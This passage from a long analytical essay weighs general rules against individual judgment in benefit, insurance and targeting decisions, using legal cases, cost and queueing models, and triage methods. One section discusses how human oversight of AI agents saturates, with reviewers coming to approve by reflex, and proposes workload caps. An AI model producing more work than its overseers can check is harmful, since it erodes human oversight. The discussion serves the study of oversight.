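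Jonsen accepts that cases come with maxims, short general statements that often conflict, and says that the casuist's job is to determine which maxim should govern the case. Beauchamp replies that people who believe in principles do the same. The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests, since Beauchamp also thinks that principles are too abstract to apply until people have worked out what they mean in practice. They still disagree about where principles get their authority. For casuists, principles summarize what people have learned from cases, so a clash with a settled case counts against the principle. Beauchamp would sometimes revise the principle and sometimes the judgment about the case.

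His more worrying objection is that casuists have no clear way to stop a bad analogy from spreading. If officials treat one claimant too harshly and then use her case as a guide, they will repeat the mistake. He says casuistry declined after 1650, when it became clear that rival casuists could justify opposite conclusions, and that it got a reputation for laxity. An official can probably find a lenient comparison for a claimant they like and a strict one for a claimant they dislike.

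### Assessing each person on their own merits

Supporters of case-by-case deliberation often appeal to individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each person's case on its own merits and not by generalizing from others. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this idea. This is plausible because a conventional program follows instructions written before the claimant applied, and a statistical model scores her according to what happened to people who resembled her. Both treat her as a member of a group, whereas a person can notice something about her that the designers never considered and decide that it matters. Language models weaken this contrast because they can read a claimant's letter and respond to a fact that no programmer listed.

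Individual justice requires the decision-maker to set comparisons between people aside, so it differs from what computer scientists call individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar results. An earlier paper by Binns, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), argues that individual fairness doesn't fundamentally conflict with fairness between groups. Reconciling individual justice with consistency is harder, and Binns names this as one of two challenges for systems that combine software with human judgment. The other is that such systems may apply human judgment unevenly. If officials think carefully about some claimants and leave the rest to software, only some people get individual justice, and they may be the people who are best at complaining.

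The main reply to Binns is that people generalize too. An official who hears that a claimant is on chemotherapy can guess why she missed an interview, but only because the official knows something about other patients. Aristotle similarly wrote in the *Rhetoric* that doctors have no theory of what will cure Socrates in particular, only of what will help patients of a certain type, because individuals vary too much for systematic knowledge. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, asks whether respecting people really requires treating each of them as a completely new case, without expecting other cases to be a guide.

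Jorgensen also rejects the idea that a right to be "treated as an individual" is a right to treatment tailored to the person. A statistical model with hundreds of variables can tailor its output more finely than a judge who uses a few broad categories, so tailoring can't be what critics of such models want. A tailored decision may also be worse for the person who gets it.

Perhaps a decision should depend on what the person has done, and not on what similar people do. Jorgensen discusses Charles Shonubi, whom a US court convicted of smuggling heroin on eight trips. His sentence depended on the total quantity, but the authorities knew only how much he was carrying when they caught him. The trial court multiplied that amount by eight. Shonubi appealed, and the appeal court rejected this estimate and sent the case back for a new sentence. Prosecutors then produced statistics on other smugglers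 caught at the same airport using the same method. The appeal court rejected these too, because they were about drug trafficking in general and not specifically about him.

In Jorgensen's view, the right protects people's claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the rule of law. It allows prediction from statistics if people can tell which facts will count against them and can act to avoid them, and if any burdens they can't avoid are fairly shared or bring those same people a larger benefit. She developed this view for criminal law, but it is also useful for decisions about welfare benefits. A rule about missed interviews lets people tell what will count against them, provided that the agency explains it clearly, but it doesn't give anyone in hospital a way to avoid missing the interview.

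A claimant has more to gain from a decision-maker who can consider facts the rule doesn't list and is allowed to change the decision because of them, so it's probably a mistake to ask for one who doesn't generalize.

### What rules protect

Aristotle also argues for rules. In the *Rhetoric* he says that well-drawn laws should leave judges as little as possible to decide, for three reasons. It is easier to find a few sensible people to write laws than a large number to judge cases. Lawmakers can think for a long time, while judges have to decide at short notice. Most important, in his view, lawmakers decide in advance and in general, while judges have real people in front of them, and friendship, hatred or self-interest may cloud their view. Judges must still decide questions of fact, such as whether something happened, because no lawmaker could have foreseen the answer. This is consistent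 with his account of equity, which applies when a good law gives the wrong result in a particular case.

In a benefits agency, a small team can spend months on a rule and consult doctors, claimants and lawyers about it, whereas a caseworker may have only a few minutes to decide a case. A rule that doesn't mention a claimant's name, accent or neighbourhood also gives a prejudiced official less opportunity to discriminate, but it doesn't remove the opportunity entirely. If the rule has an exception for "good cause", for example, the official still chooses whose excuse to believe.

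Rules should also make decisions more consistent. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag measured inconsistency among American asylum judges in *Refugee Roulette* (2007). In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Differences in the strength of applicants' claims can hardly explain such a gap between judges of the same court. For many applicants, the choice of judge must have mattered more than anything they said about their own lives. Anyone who defends case-by-case judgment has to defend it as people like these judges practise it.

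Treating like cases alike is an old principle of justice. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, agree that a fair procedure must follow it, but they deny that software does so just by applying the same criteria to everyone. They imagine a lender whose model accurately predicts who will repay a mortgage. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she couldn't find affordable childcare. A couple live in a district that lenders once refused to serve and that still has underfunded schools and few amenities. Another applicant presents the same credit risk but has suffered no comparable injustice. The model treats them all alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think the applicants differ in ways that matter morally, and that deciding which differences count takes human deliberation.

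A lender might answer that its job is to assess risk, and that the government should compensate people for injustice. That is reasonable, but it is a moral position about which differences matter, so it supports their point. The consistency argument doesn't favour every rule, because a rule is only consistent about the features it lists.

People can deliberate about which differences between cases matter when they write the rule, and return to the question when a new kind of case shows that they missed something. If officials instead decided afresh in each case who is like whom, one might make allowance for the single mother's career gaps while another ignored them. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach themselves want designers to take account of structural injustice when they build a system, and people to examine what it produces.

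Predictability is a separate benefit of general rules. Hooker imagines a farmer who asks her neighbour to help with her harvest now and promises to help with his next month. Each will go bankrupt without the other's help. The neighbour can't sue her or damage her reputation if she breaks her promise, and he knows nothing about her except that she is a sincere particularist. She therefore believes that a promise may count for nothing in some circumstances, and she can't say beforehand which ones. Hooker doubts that the neighbour should trust her, but if he doesn't, both farms suffer.

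The example is a little unfair to particularists. Hooker admits the ones he knows are perfectly reliable, though he suspects they don't really live by their theory. A follower of Ross may also break a promise when something else matters more. But claimants are in much the same position as Patty's neighbour, because they know nothing about the official who will open their file. If they can read the rule, they can work out which documents to send, whether to turn down a few hours' work and whether an appeal is likely to succeed. They can't work out any of this from an official's promise to consider everything carefully.

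John Rawls, in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), explained why someone might follow a rule even when breaking it would do more good. He distinguished between justifying a practice and justifying an act within it. A legislator can defend punishment by its effects on society, but a judge who sends someone to prison should justify the decision by what that person did and what the law says about it. Similarly, a baseball player can argue at a meeting about the rules that batters should get four strikes, but he can't ask for a fourth strike during a game on the grounds that it would be best on the whole this time.

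If each official waives the deadline whenever that seems best overall, the agency no longer has a deadline for claimants to rely on. But Rawls's distinction doesn't settle which practice the agency should have. It could have a strict deadline, or a deadline plus an official who hears excuses. That official would be following the practice when she made an exception. So it is hard to excuse Young's cut-off by saying that the staff followed the rules, because nobody had a good reason for leaving such an official out of the practice.

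### A table in place of expert testimony

An agency can also use a rule for one part of a decision and judgment for another. The U.S. Supreme Court considered an attempt to do this in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). Federal disability benefits went only to people who could not do their previous work or, given their age, education and experience, any other substantial work that existed in the national economy. It didn't matter whether there was a vacancy nearby or anyone would hire them. Until 1978, the government relied on vocational experts, who ordinarily testified at a hearing about which jobs a claimant could do. Critics complained that the experts treated similar claimants differently. The system was also large, with about 2.3 million claims and more than 250,000 hearings in the 1981 fiscal year.

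In 1978 the government replaced this testimony with a table. A judge first assessed the claimant's physical ability, age, education and work experience, then looked up the answer for that combination. For example, the answer was that enough jobs existed for someone who could do light work, was approaching what the regulations called advanced age, had a limited education but could communicate in English, and had done only unskilled work.

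Carmen Campbell, a 52-year-old hotel maid with a back condition and high blood pressure, fitted that description, according to the administrative judge who heard her claim. He used the table and refused her benefits. An appeals court overturned the refusal because nobody had named specific jobs that she could do. The Supreme Court disagreed and allowed the government to use the table. It reasoned that abilities differ from person to person, so a hearing has to establish them, but the jobs available in the national economy are the same for every claimant. The government could therefore settle the question of available jobs once, instead of at every hearing. The regulations also barred judges from using the table for someone with limitations that it left out, and from applying the age bands mechanically to borderline cases.

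All nine justices accepted the table, but the hearing troubled two of them. The outcome depended on whether Campbell could do light work, which meant sometimes lifting 20 pounds. One doctor had written that she could return to "light-duty work" but hadn't explained what he meant. Another had said that she could lift no more than 10 pounds. When the judge asked whether she could bend, she replied that she couldn't and that her doctor had warned her not to lift weights. The judge said "Uh-huh" and remarked that she had stood up several times. He never asked how much she could lift, and Campbell, who had no lawyer and limited English, didn't know that the case depended on it.

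Campbell applied again later, and the government found she had been disabled since January 1981. Her health may have got worse in the meantime, but Justice Brennan noted that the evidence seemed similar, except that the second judge had taken account of her serious emotional difficulties. If the first decision was wrong, the mistake probably came not from the table but from the part the government had left to individual judgment, which the first judge did badly. Justice Marshall thought the appeals court had asked for something useful. If the first judge had named a few light jobs, Campbell could have explained why she couldn't do them, and he would have learned what he had failed to ask.

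The court's distinction is a good starting point for sorting other decisions. Indiana could use a general rule for how many days claimants get to rebook an interview, but somebody has to examine each case to decide whether a claimant has refused to cooperate. The distinction is less helpful when the disagreement is about values, because the court was discussing a question of fact. Even this table contained value judgments, such as how many jobs are enough and where each age band begins.

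### Comparing the costs

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the resources that the two approaches require. He defined a rule as a law that gets its content before people act, and a standard as one that gets its content afterwards, when somebody judges what they did. "Don't drive above 50" is a rule, and "don't drive too fast" is a standard. A good rule takes a lot of work to write, but people only have to do that work once, whereas a standard is easy to write but someone has to work out what it requires in every case. Rules therefore tend to be the better choice when the same kind of case comes up very often.

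This invented example also includes the consequences of mistakes. Here, a decision is wrong if a panel with the full file and ample time would reverse it.

- A general rule costs $2,000,000 to write and $5 per case to apply. It gives the wrong decision in 4% of cases.
- Judging each case costs $100,000 to set up and $60 per case. It gives the wrong decision in 2% of cases.

Suppose each wrong decision does $500 of harm. The rule then costs $5 plus 4% of $500, or $25 per case. Judging each case individually costs $60 plus 2% of $500, or $70 per case. The rule saves $45 per case but costs $1,900,000 more to set up, so it becomes cheaper overall after about 42,000 cases (1,900,000 ÷ 45).

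The result depends heavily on the harm that a wrong decision does:

| Harm per wrong decision | Rule, cost per case | Case judgment, cost per case | Volume above which the rule is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5 | $60 | about 34,500 cases |
| $500 | $25 | $70 | about 42,200 cases |
| $1,500 | $65 | $90 | 76,000 cases |
| $2,500 | $105 | $110 | 380,000 cases |
| $2,750 | $115 | $115 | none |
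| $5,000 | $205 | $160 | none |

Case judgment costs $55 more per case and prevents two wrong decisions in every hundred cases, or $2,750 for each wrong decision prevented. If a wrong decision does more than $2,750 of harm, case judgment is cheaper at every volume once that harm is counted. An agency that says it has too many cases to judge individually may really be assigning a low dollar value to the harm its mistakes do.

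At these invented rates, re-evaluating the 1.8 million people in Indiana's caseload would produce 72,000 wrong decisions under the rule and 36,000 under case judgment. The rule would cost $11 million to run, and case judgment about $108 million.

Rare but severe errors can greatly raise the average harm of a wrong decision. Suppose 99 out of 100 wrong decisions each do $500 of harm, but the hundredth does $250,000 because somebody goes without cancer treatment. The average is then $2,995, and case judgment is cheaper at every volume. An official who looked only at typical cases would miss this. The agency should also count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately, since a general rule and case judgment may produce them in different proportions.

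Adding up the mistakes does not show who suffers from them. A rule's mistakes tend to fall on the same kinds of people, such as patients in hospital. That is unfair to those people, but it also makes the mistakes easier to find, and one amendment can fix thousands of them. Mistakes in individual judgment may be scattered among claimants or follow an official's prejudices, and correcting them usually means reopening files one at a time.

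The sum also leaves out predictability, consistency and the value people place on being heard. It ignores how people change their behaviour once they know the rule, which was an important part of Kaplow's analysis. Some will use a published rule to plan their lives, and a few will use it to cheat. The sum also treats writing the rule as a single expense, but rules need updating. A table of available jobs, for instance, goes out of date as the economy changes. Finally, the sum assumes that every case has a right answer. If the expert panel would disagree about the man who missed three interviews, neither method has a clear error rate for cases like his.

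Software changes some of these costs. Kaplow distinguished between how early a law gets its content and how complicated it is, and a rule can be very complicated. Extra conditions used to make a rule slow and expensive for staff to apply, but a computer can check 300 conditions almost as cheaply as three. An agency can therefore add exceptions for hospital stays, deafness and religious duties. But the agency still has to think of each exception, and somebody must record the facts it depends on.

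The example also offers only two choices. Suppose the agency applies the rule to everyone but has an official examine one case in ten, at $60 each, and this reduces wrong decisions from 4% to 2.5%. The average cost per case is then $23.50 ($5 for the rule, $6 for the officials and $12.50 for the remaining mistakes), compared with $25 for the rule alone. But the officials would have to correct 15 of the 40 wrong decisions in every 1,000 cases. A random tenth of the cases would contain only about four, so the agency would have to select cases where a mistake is more likely.

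Both uses of officials also depend on how much time the $60 pays for. If an official's time costs the agency $40 an hour, $60 pays for an hour and a half, which is enough to read a file, make a phone call and think about the answer. An agency that allowed ten minutes per file would spend less than $7, but it would have no reason to expect only 2% of its decisions to be wrong.

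## Working out how much time each case can get

A hypothetical benefits agency has to decide 1,000,000 renewals a year and employs 30 reviewers. After holidays, training and meetings, each reviewer has 1,500 hours a year to read files, for a total of 45,000 hours. If they reviewed every renewal, they could spend an average of 2.7 minutes on each. That is long enough to confirm that a deadline has passed, but not to phone a hospital and find the right ward.

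Suppose that proper deliberation takes 45 minutes, which covers reading the file, making a phone call, thinking about the answer and writing down the reasons. The invented agency's staff can then deliberate properly on 60,000 cases a year, or 6% of renewals. This is the agency's review capacity, the number of cases its available reviewers can examine properly in a given period. Covering every renewal would take 750,000 hours a year, or 500 reviewers.

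The 45-minute estimate is the figure most open to argument. The same staff could review 135,000 cases if 20 minutes each were enough, but only 15,000 if a typical case needed three hours. Any plausible estimate leaves the total far below a million.

### Why cases wait

Even 60,000 is optimistic, because it leaves the reviewers no slack. Cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others, so a queue forms well before the work exceeds the hours available.

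The simplest model has one reviewer and cases that arrive at random. Let *s* be the average time a case takes and *ρ* the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. A new case finds an average of *L* unfinished cases ahead of it. Each takes *s* on average, so the new case waits *W* = *L* × *s*. (The model assumes that the lengths of cases follow an exponential distribution, which means that a half-finished case needs as much more time, on average, as a fresh one.) Little's law, a general result about queues, makes *L* equal to the rate at which cases arrive, *ρ* / *s*, multiplied by the time each spends in the office, *W* + *s*. Combining the two equations gives *W* = *ρ* × (*W* + *s*), and therefore:

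*W* = *s* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait, in service times | Average wait if a case takes 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 45 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 3 working hours |
| 90% | 9 | 6.75 working hours |
| 98% | 49 | 36.75 working hours |
| 99% | 99 | 74.25 working hours |

If a reviewer is busy 98% of the time instead of 90%, they finish about 9% more cases, but people wait more than five times as long. Waits are much shorter when thirty reviewers share one queue, because one of them is usually about to finish. If those thirty were busy 98% of the time, people would wait a little over an hour on average.

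Organizing the queue differently doesn't help if work keeps arriving faster than people can do it. If the invented agency sent all its renewals for a 45-minute review, its backlog would grow by 940,000 unread files every year.

### Real volumes and real speeds

American health insurers process about 5 billion claims a year and deny about 850 million of them, according to The Week's *When the insurer says ‘no’*. The total is hard to trace to an official count. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by the company CureIS Healthcare, attributes a similar figure to the federal Medicare agency and KFF, a health research organization, but doesn't name a document.

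The official data on denials cover far fewer claims. Insurers only have to report denials for plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, according to CBS News. It analysed about 1.3 billion federal claims over three years, or about 430 million a year, which is less than a tenth of the supposed total. The denial rates are similar, though. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* reports that HealthCare.gov insurers refused 20% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, while The Week's figures imply 17% for the whole industry.

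If insurers do deny 850 million claims a year, spending ten minutes on each denial would take about 94,000 full-time reviewers. Many denials probably concern duplicate bills or missing codes and don't need a doctor's judgment, but reviewing even a tenth of all denials would take about 9,400 reviewers.

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked whether the company accepted a test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said that if the company didn't, a doctor signed the denial in a batch without opening the patient's file. Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, and would take 225,000 hours at 45 minutes each.

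Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said these reviews happen after treatment, so they determine who pays, not whether the patient gets care. Two members later sued, and The Hospitalist reports that the company called their lawsuit "highly questionable".

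The speed figure comes from Cigna's own documents, so it is fairly well established, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong. Using a simple list of acceptable tests might give the right answer most of the time, but it gave the wrong one for Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor had ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test found a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

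Cigna had previously paid many small claims without looking at them, because processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. Officials expected to refuse more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Those refusals would have lost money if a doctor had reviewed each one properly. The cost of deliberation had therefore been protecting patients, since paying a small claim was cheaper than reviewing it. The software made refusals cheaper without reducing the cost of considering a claim.

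Reviewers rushed through cases before this kind of software existed. In WLRN's *The 'unintended consequences' of using AI in health insurance coverage decisions*, Jude Odu, who used to work in UnitedHealthcare's appeals and denials department, recalls nurses and a medical director discussing a case for "maybe 30 seconds" before denying it. This is one man's memory, but it is a reason not to compare software with a careful doctor who may never have reviewed the cases.

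Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is about one target every 86 seconds, but people working in parallel could have spent longer on each one. Ten officers on duty around the clock, dividing the targets among them, could have spent about 14 minutes on each, and a hundred could have spent 2.4 hours. Planners may also have examined some targets before the war.

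People disagree about how much human judgment was involved. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran a language model made by Anthropic. According to a June report in The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what part, if any, the model had played in that strike. Even if a person approved every target, how long they had and what they could check still matter.

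### When reviewers fall behind for good

*The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026) argues that when AI systems persistently produce more than people can check, reviewers keep signing but stop examining what they sign. A later paper, *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), expresses the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items, *L* is the review time each one needs and *C* is the time available. For the invented agency, *V* × *L* is 750,000 hours and *C* is 45,000, so reviewing everything would take almost 17 times the hours available.

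Managers may not notice the decline, because they only hear about the mistakes that reviewers catch. Suppose an office handles 10,000 items, 5% contain a mistake, and reviewers catch 80% of these. They catch 400 mistakes and miss 100. If the volume then doubles and hurried reviewers catch only 30%, they catch 300 and miss 700. The office's records show fewer mistakes, even though it is missing seven times as many.

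Naito cites research by Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less for prior art and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. This is good evidence that cutting review time makes review worse, though it doesn't show that review ever becomes a mere formality.

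He then argues that hiring can't solve the problem if the work grows at a compound rate and the staff grows by a fixed number each year. Suppose an office starts with twice the capacity it needs and its workload grows by 30% a year. Without any hiring, the workload exceeds capacity after 2.6 years. Adding a tenth of the original staff every year extends this to 3.9 years, and doubling the staff at the start, with no later hiring, extends it to 5.3 years.

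Naito prefers to slow the growth, because this multiplies the time remaining instead of adding a fixed amount. That advantage depends on how much slack the office has. In this example, halving the growth rate to 15% gives the office 5.0 years, slightly less than doubling the staff does. An office close to its limit gains more from hiring, at least at first. If growth stops, the office never reaches the limit.

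More accurate AI does not necessarily reduce the number of mistakes either. Naito imagines a regulator that receives 1,000 drug applications a year and wrongly approves a harmful drug in 0.1% of cases, or one a year. AI then raises the number of applications to 100,000, while better screening cuts the error rate to 0.01%. The regulator now approves ten harmful drugs a year. The example is a fair warning against looking only at the error rate, but it leaves out the benefits of the extra good drugs, which might outweigh the harm.

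#### Limiting what comes in

Naito proposes limiting the amount of work that reaches reviewers. An office would estimate how long each submission will take from features a computer can count, such as the number of pages, claims and references in a patent application. It would also cap the total time reviewers spend, say at 100 hours a week, and carry over unfinished work. Anyone whose submission was unusually heavy, or who had used up their allowance, would have to offset the extra load with their own time.

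As an example, Naito describes making such a person wait at an office that checks their identity, for perhaps two hours, or longer for a heavier submission. A computer can produce 100,000 applications almost for free, but somebody would have to wait 100,000 times to submit them. Naito doesn't recommend this as it stands, because it would be hard on people who are disabled or poor, or who live far away. He offers it to show that an office can restrict the volume of submissions without judging their content. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv introduced a simpler limit of two submissions per person each month.

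The cap protects reviewers from overload, but it doesn't stop a backlog from growing. In Naito's simulations, the full scheme delays overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone. Those results depend on ranges he assumed, and most of the advantage disappears if people learn to get round the scoring within about six years. The cap's main benefit may be honesty, because it forces an office to say whom it is keeping waiting, rather than take on too many cases and pretend to have examined them all.

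Naito limits his argument to fields where anyone can submit work, mistakes do serious harm, no mechanical check can establish the right answer, and people or organizations are accountable for mistakes. Patent offices fit. Japan received 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting tools. Benefit renewals fit less well, because the number of claimants limits the number of renewals. The invented agency is short of time because it has only 30 reviewers, and it would still be short if its workload never grew. New applications and appeals could grow faster if people used AI to write them, but making a sick person wait in an office to appeal would repeat what went wrong in Indiana.

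#### Too many agents to watch

An organization that uses AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, can itself create more cases than its reviewers can handle. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this oversight saturation in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Agents act faster than people can follow, and adding agents multiplies the activity. Reviewers who get one approval request after another become tired, trust the output too readily and eventually approve by reflex. This may go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

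Reid and his co-authors suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer based on how risky the decisions are. The organization would track figures such as approvals per hour, the time spent on each request and the age of the queue. If the workload exceeded the maximum, the organization would have to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. This is more practical than limiting patent applications, because the organization can pause its own agents.

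An organization could set the maximum by comparing reviewers' workloads with the mistakes that later come to light, as Naito suggests, and keeping workloads below the level at which mistakes start to rise. But it would also have to want a limit. Cigna gave its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many of these claims they had cleared, and a company can use such numbers to rush reviewers as well as to slow them down.

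### How much procedure a person is owed

A government can't give every case unlimited time, so it has to decide how much is enough. American courts use a test from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that his disability appeared to have ended. He wrote back to disagree, but the agency went ahead, and he could have a hearing only after his payments stopped. He sued, arguing that *Goldberg v. Kelly* had given welfare recipients a hearing before they lost their benefits.

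The court weighed three things:

- what the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to get the decision wrong, and how much an additional safeguard would help
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would take

The court ruled against Eldridge by six votes to two. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so the court thought people who wrongly lost them would usually suffer less than people who wrongly lost welfare, even though a final decision after a hearing took more than a year. It also thought written medical reports would settle most cases, so a hearing would add little. Finally, it noted that money spent protecting people who didn't qualify might reduce what was available for those who did.

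These are sensible things to weigh, but the result depends on whose losses the court considers. It said that procedure should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". In dissent, Justice Brennan pointed to indications that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped, and that he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. The evidence about mistakes was also hard to interpret. The two sides' figures for the share of decisions that officials later reversed ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted.

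The court did not reduce its test to a formula, and it said that financial cost alone could not decide the matter, but a rough calculation is still useful. If a reviewer costs the invented agency $40 an hour, a 45-minute review costs $30. The review is worth paying for if the harm of a wrong decision, multiplied by how much the review reduces the chance of one, is more than $30. If a wrong decision does $500 of harm, the review must reduce that chance by more than six percentage points. If it does $250,000 of harm because somebody goes without cancer treatment, a reduction of little more than one in 10,000 is enough. An agency that gives everyone the same procedure will therefore spend too much time on some people and far too little on others.

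### Hiring, slowing down and deciding less

The invented agency could hire another 470 reviewers. At $40 an hour they would cost $28.2 million a year, or about $28 per renewal. That is a lot of money but not an impossible sum, since it's less than 0.6% of what the agency pays out if the average claimant receives $5,000 a year. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the development of Cigna's system, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors and would add to the cost of medicine. The agency might also struggle to find 470 people with good judgment, and a claimant's result could depend on which of the 500 reviewers handled the file.

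Slowing down helps with a temporary surge, or when an organization sets its own pace, as it does with AI agents. Commanders can also strike fewer targets a day, though they may object that delay gives the enemy time to move or attack. But the invented agency gains no extra hours by slowing down. If payments continue while people wait, claimants are safe, but the agency keeps paying some who no longer qualify. If payments stop, the wait itself harms claimants, as it harmed Omega Young.

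A more promising reply is to make fewer decisions. The agency could renew each person's benefits every two years instead of every year, which would halve the number of decisions. It could also drop requirements that create unnecessary decisions. For example, if interviews weren't compulsory, the agency wouldn't have to decide what to do about people who missed them. But people who no longer qualify would keep their benefits for longer, and the agency would need to estimate how much that would cost.

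| What the invented agency does | Time per case if staff review everything | Share of cases that can get 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps 30 reviewers and annual renewals | 2.7 minutes | 6% |
| Doubles its reviewers to 60 | 5.4 minutes | 12% |
| Renews every two years | 5.4 minutes | 12% |
| Does both | 10.8 minutes | 24% |
| Hires 470 more reviewers, making 500, and keeps annual renewals | 45 minutes | 100% |

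With its present staff, the agency could give everyone 45 minutes only if it renewed each person's benefits about once every 17 years. Even if it doubled its staff and halved the number of renewals, three-quarters of the files would still not get a proper review. Unless it hires hundreds of people, the agency has to let software handle most renewals and choose which ones its reviewers see. If those choices are bad, the reviewers could spend all their time on people who were never at risk and still miss somebody like Young.

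## Choosing which cases a person reviews

The invented agency can properly review 60,000 of its 1,000,000 renewals a year, so it needs triage, which means sorting cases so that software decides some and others go to a person. Suppose the software gets 30,000 renewals wrong, or 3%. If reviewers picked 60,000 files at random, they would reach only about 1,800 of the mistakes.

### Ways to select cases

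The agency could start with the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those of people having cancer treatment or about to lose their home. This protects the people with the most to lose, if the agency knows who they are, but reviewers will spend much of their time confirming correct decisions.

Reviewers will usually find more mistakes per hour if they get the cases where the software is least certain, such as those where it estimates a 50% chance that someone no longer qualifies, rather than 2% or 98%. But a mistake in an uncertain case may do little harm. Suppose one decision has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would do $500 of harm. Another has a 1% chance of being wrong, but a mistake would do $250,000 of harm because somebody would go without cancer treatment. The expected harm is $150 in the first case and $2,500 in the second, so a reviewer should look at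 the second, even though the software is almost certain about it.

Many organizations have people review only the refusals. Every decision that takes something away is then seen by a person, and software can approve the rest within minutes. But nobody looks for wrongful approvals, and there may be too many refusals to review. If the invented agency's software proposed to stop payments in more than 6% of renewals, the reviewers couldn't examine them all properly.

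Reviewing cases at the claimant's request has the advantage that claimants know things the agency doesn't. Omega Young knew why she would miss her interview, and phoned to say so. This method works badly for people who don't know they can ask or are too ill to.

Random selection finds few mistakes, but it doesn't depend on a theory of where the mistakes are, so it works best as a check on another method. Suppose the invented agency's software flags 55,000 cases, which contain 40% of the mistakes. The reviewers examine every flagged case and use their remaining time on 5,000 cases drawn at random from the rest.

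| The invented agency's renewals | Number of files | Wrong decisions among them | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 55,000 | 12,000 | 21.8% |
| Not flagged, but reviewed at random | 5,000 | about 95 | 1.9% |
| Never reviewed | 940,000 | about 17,905 | 1.9% |

With flagging, the same staff open files containing more than six times as many mistakes as they would if they picked every file at random. They still have to notice those mistakes, and nearly 18,000 others remain in files that nobody opens.

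Without the random files, the agency would know about 12,000 mistakes and might believe it had found nearly all of them. But reviewers open about 53 random files for each mistake they reach, and they might have reached up to 1,000 further mistakes if they had used that time to review more flagged cases.

### Learning to defer

Sending reviewers the most uncertain cases makes sense only if the reviewers would do better than the software, and some cases are hard for everyone. In a method called learning to defer, a system estimates whether the software or the person is more likely to get each case wrong, and sends the person the cases they would probably decide better.

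*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) credits the idea to two earlier papers. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues proposed that software should account for the strengths and weaknesses of the person who would otherwise decide. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published a way to train the software and the deferral rule together. With enough data, this method should approach the best possible division of work. Later researchers worked out how to add a deferral rule to already trained software, which would suit an agency that bought its software from a contractor.

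A simple version works like this:

1. Developers collect past cases for which they know the right decision, the software's decision and a reviewer's decision.
2. They train a model to estimate two numbers for any new case: the software's chance of a mistake, *m*, and the reviewer's, *h*.
3. The system subtracts *h* from *m*. If the result is positive, a reviewer would probably do better.
4. Reviewers have limited time, so the system ranks cases by *m* − *h* and sends them on from the top of the list until the reviewers are fully occupied. If some mistakes do more harm than others, it first multiplies *m* − *h* by the harm.

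Suppose an office has 100 cases of each of these four kinds, and its reviewers have time for 200:

| Kind of case | Software's chance of a mistake | Reviewer's chance of a mistake | Mistakes avoided by sending 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed three interviews for reasons nobody can verify | 45% | 43% | 2 |
| Income changed several times this year | 30% | 8% | 22 |
| A letter in the file explains a missed deadline | 20% | 3% | 17 |
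| Long calculation from complete records | 2% | 6% | −4 |

If the office sends its reviewers the cases that are hardest for the software, they get the first two kinds and avoid 24 mistakes. If it uses learning to defer, they get the second and third kinds and avoid 39.

The reviewer's chance of making a mistake can change, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models it as depending on how much work the person has already done. Developers set a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases that go to a person, and training penalizes the system when the share falls outside those limits. In one example the limits are 55% and 65%, which leaves the software about 40% of the cases. The invented agency can send only 6% to a person, so the software would have to decide many cases that a reviewer would handle better.

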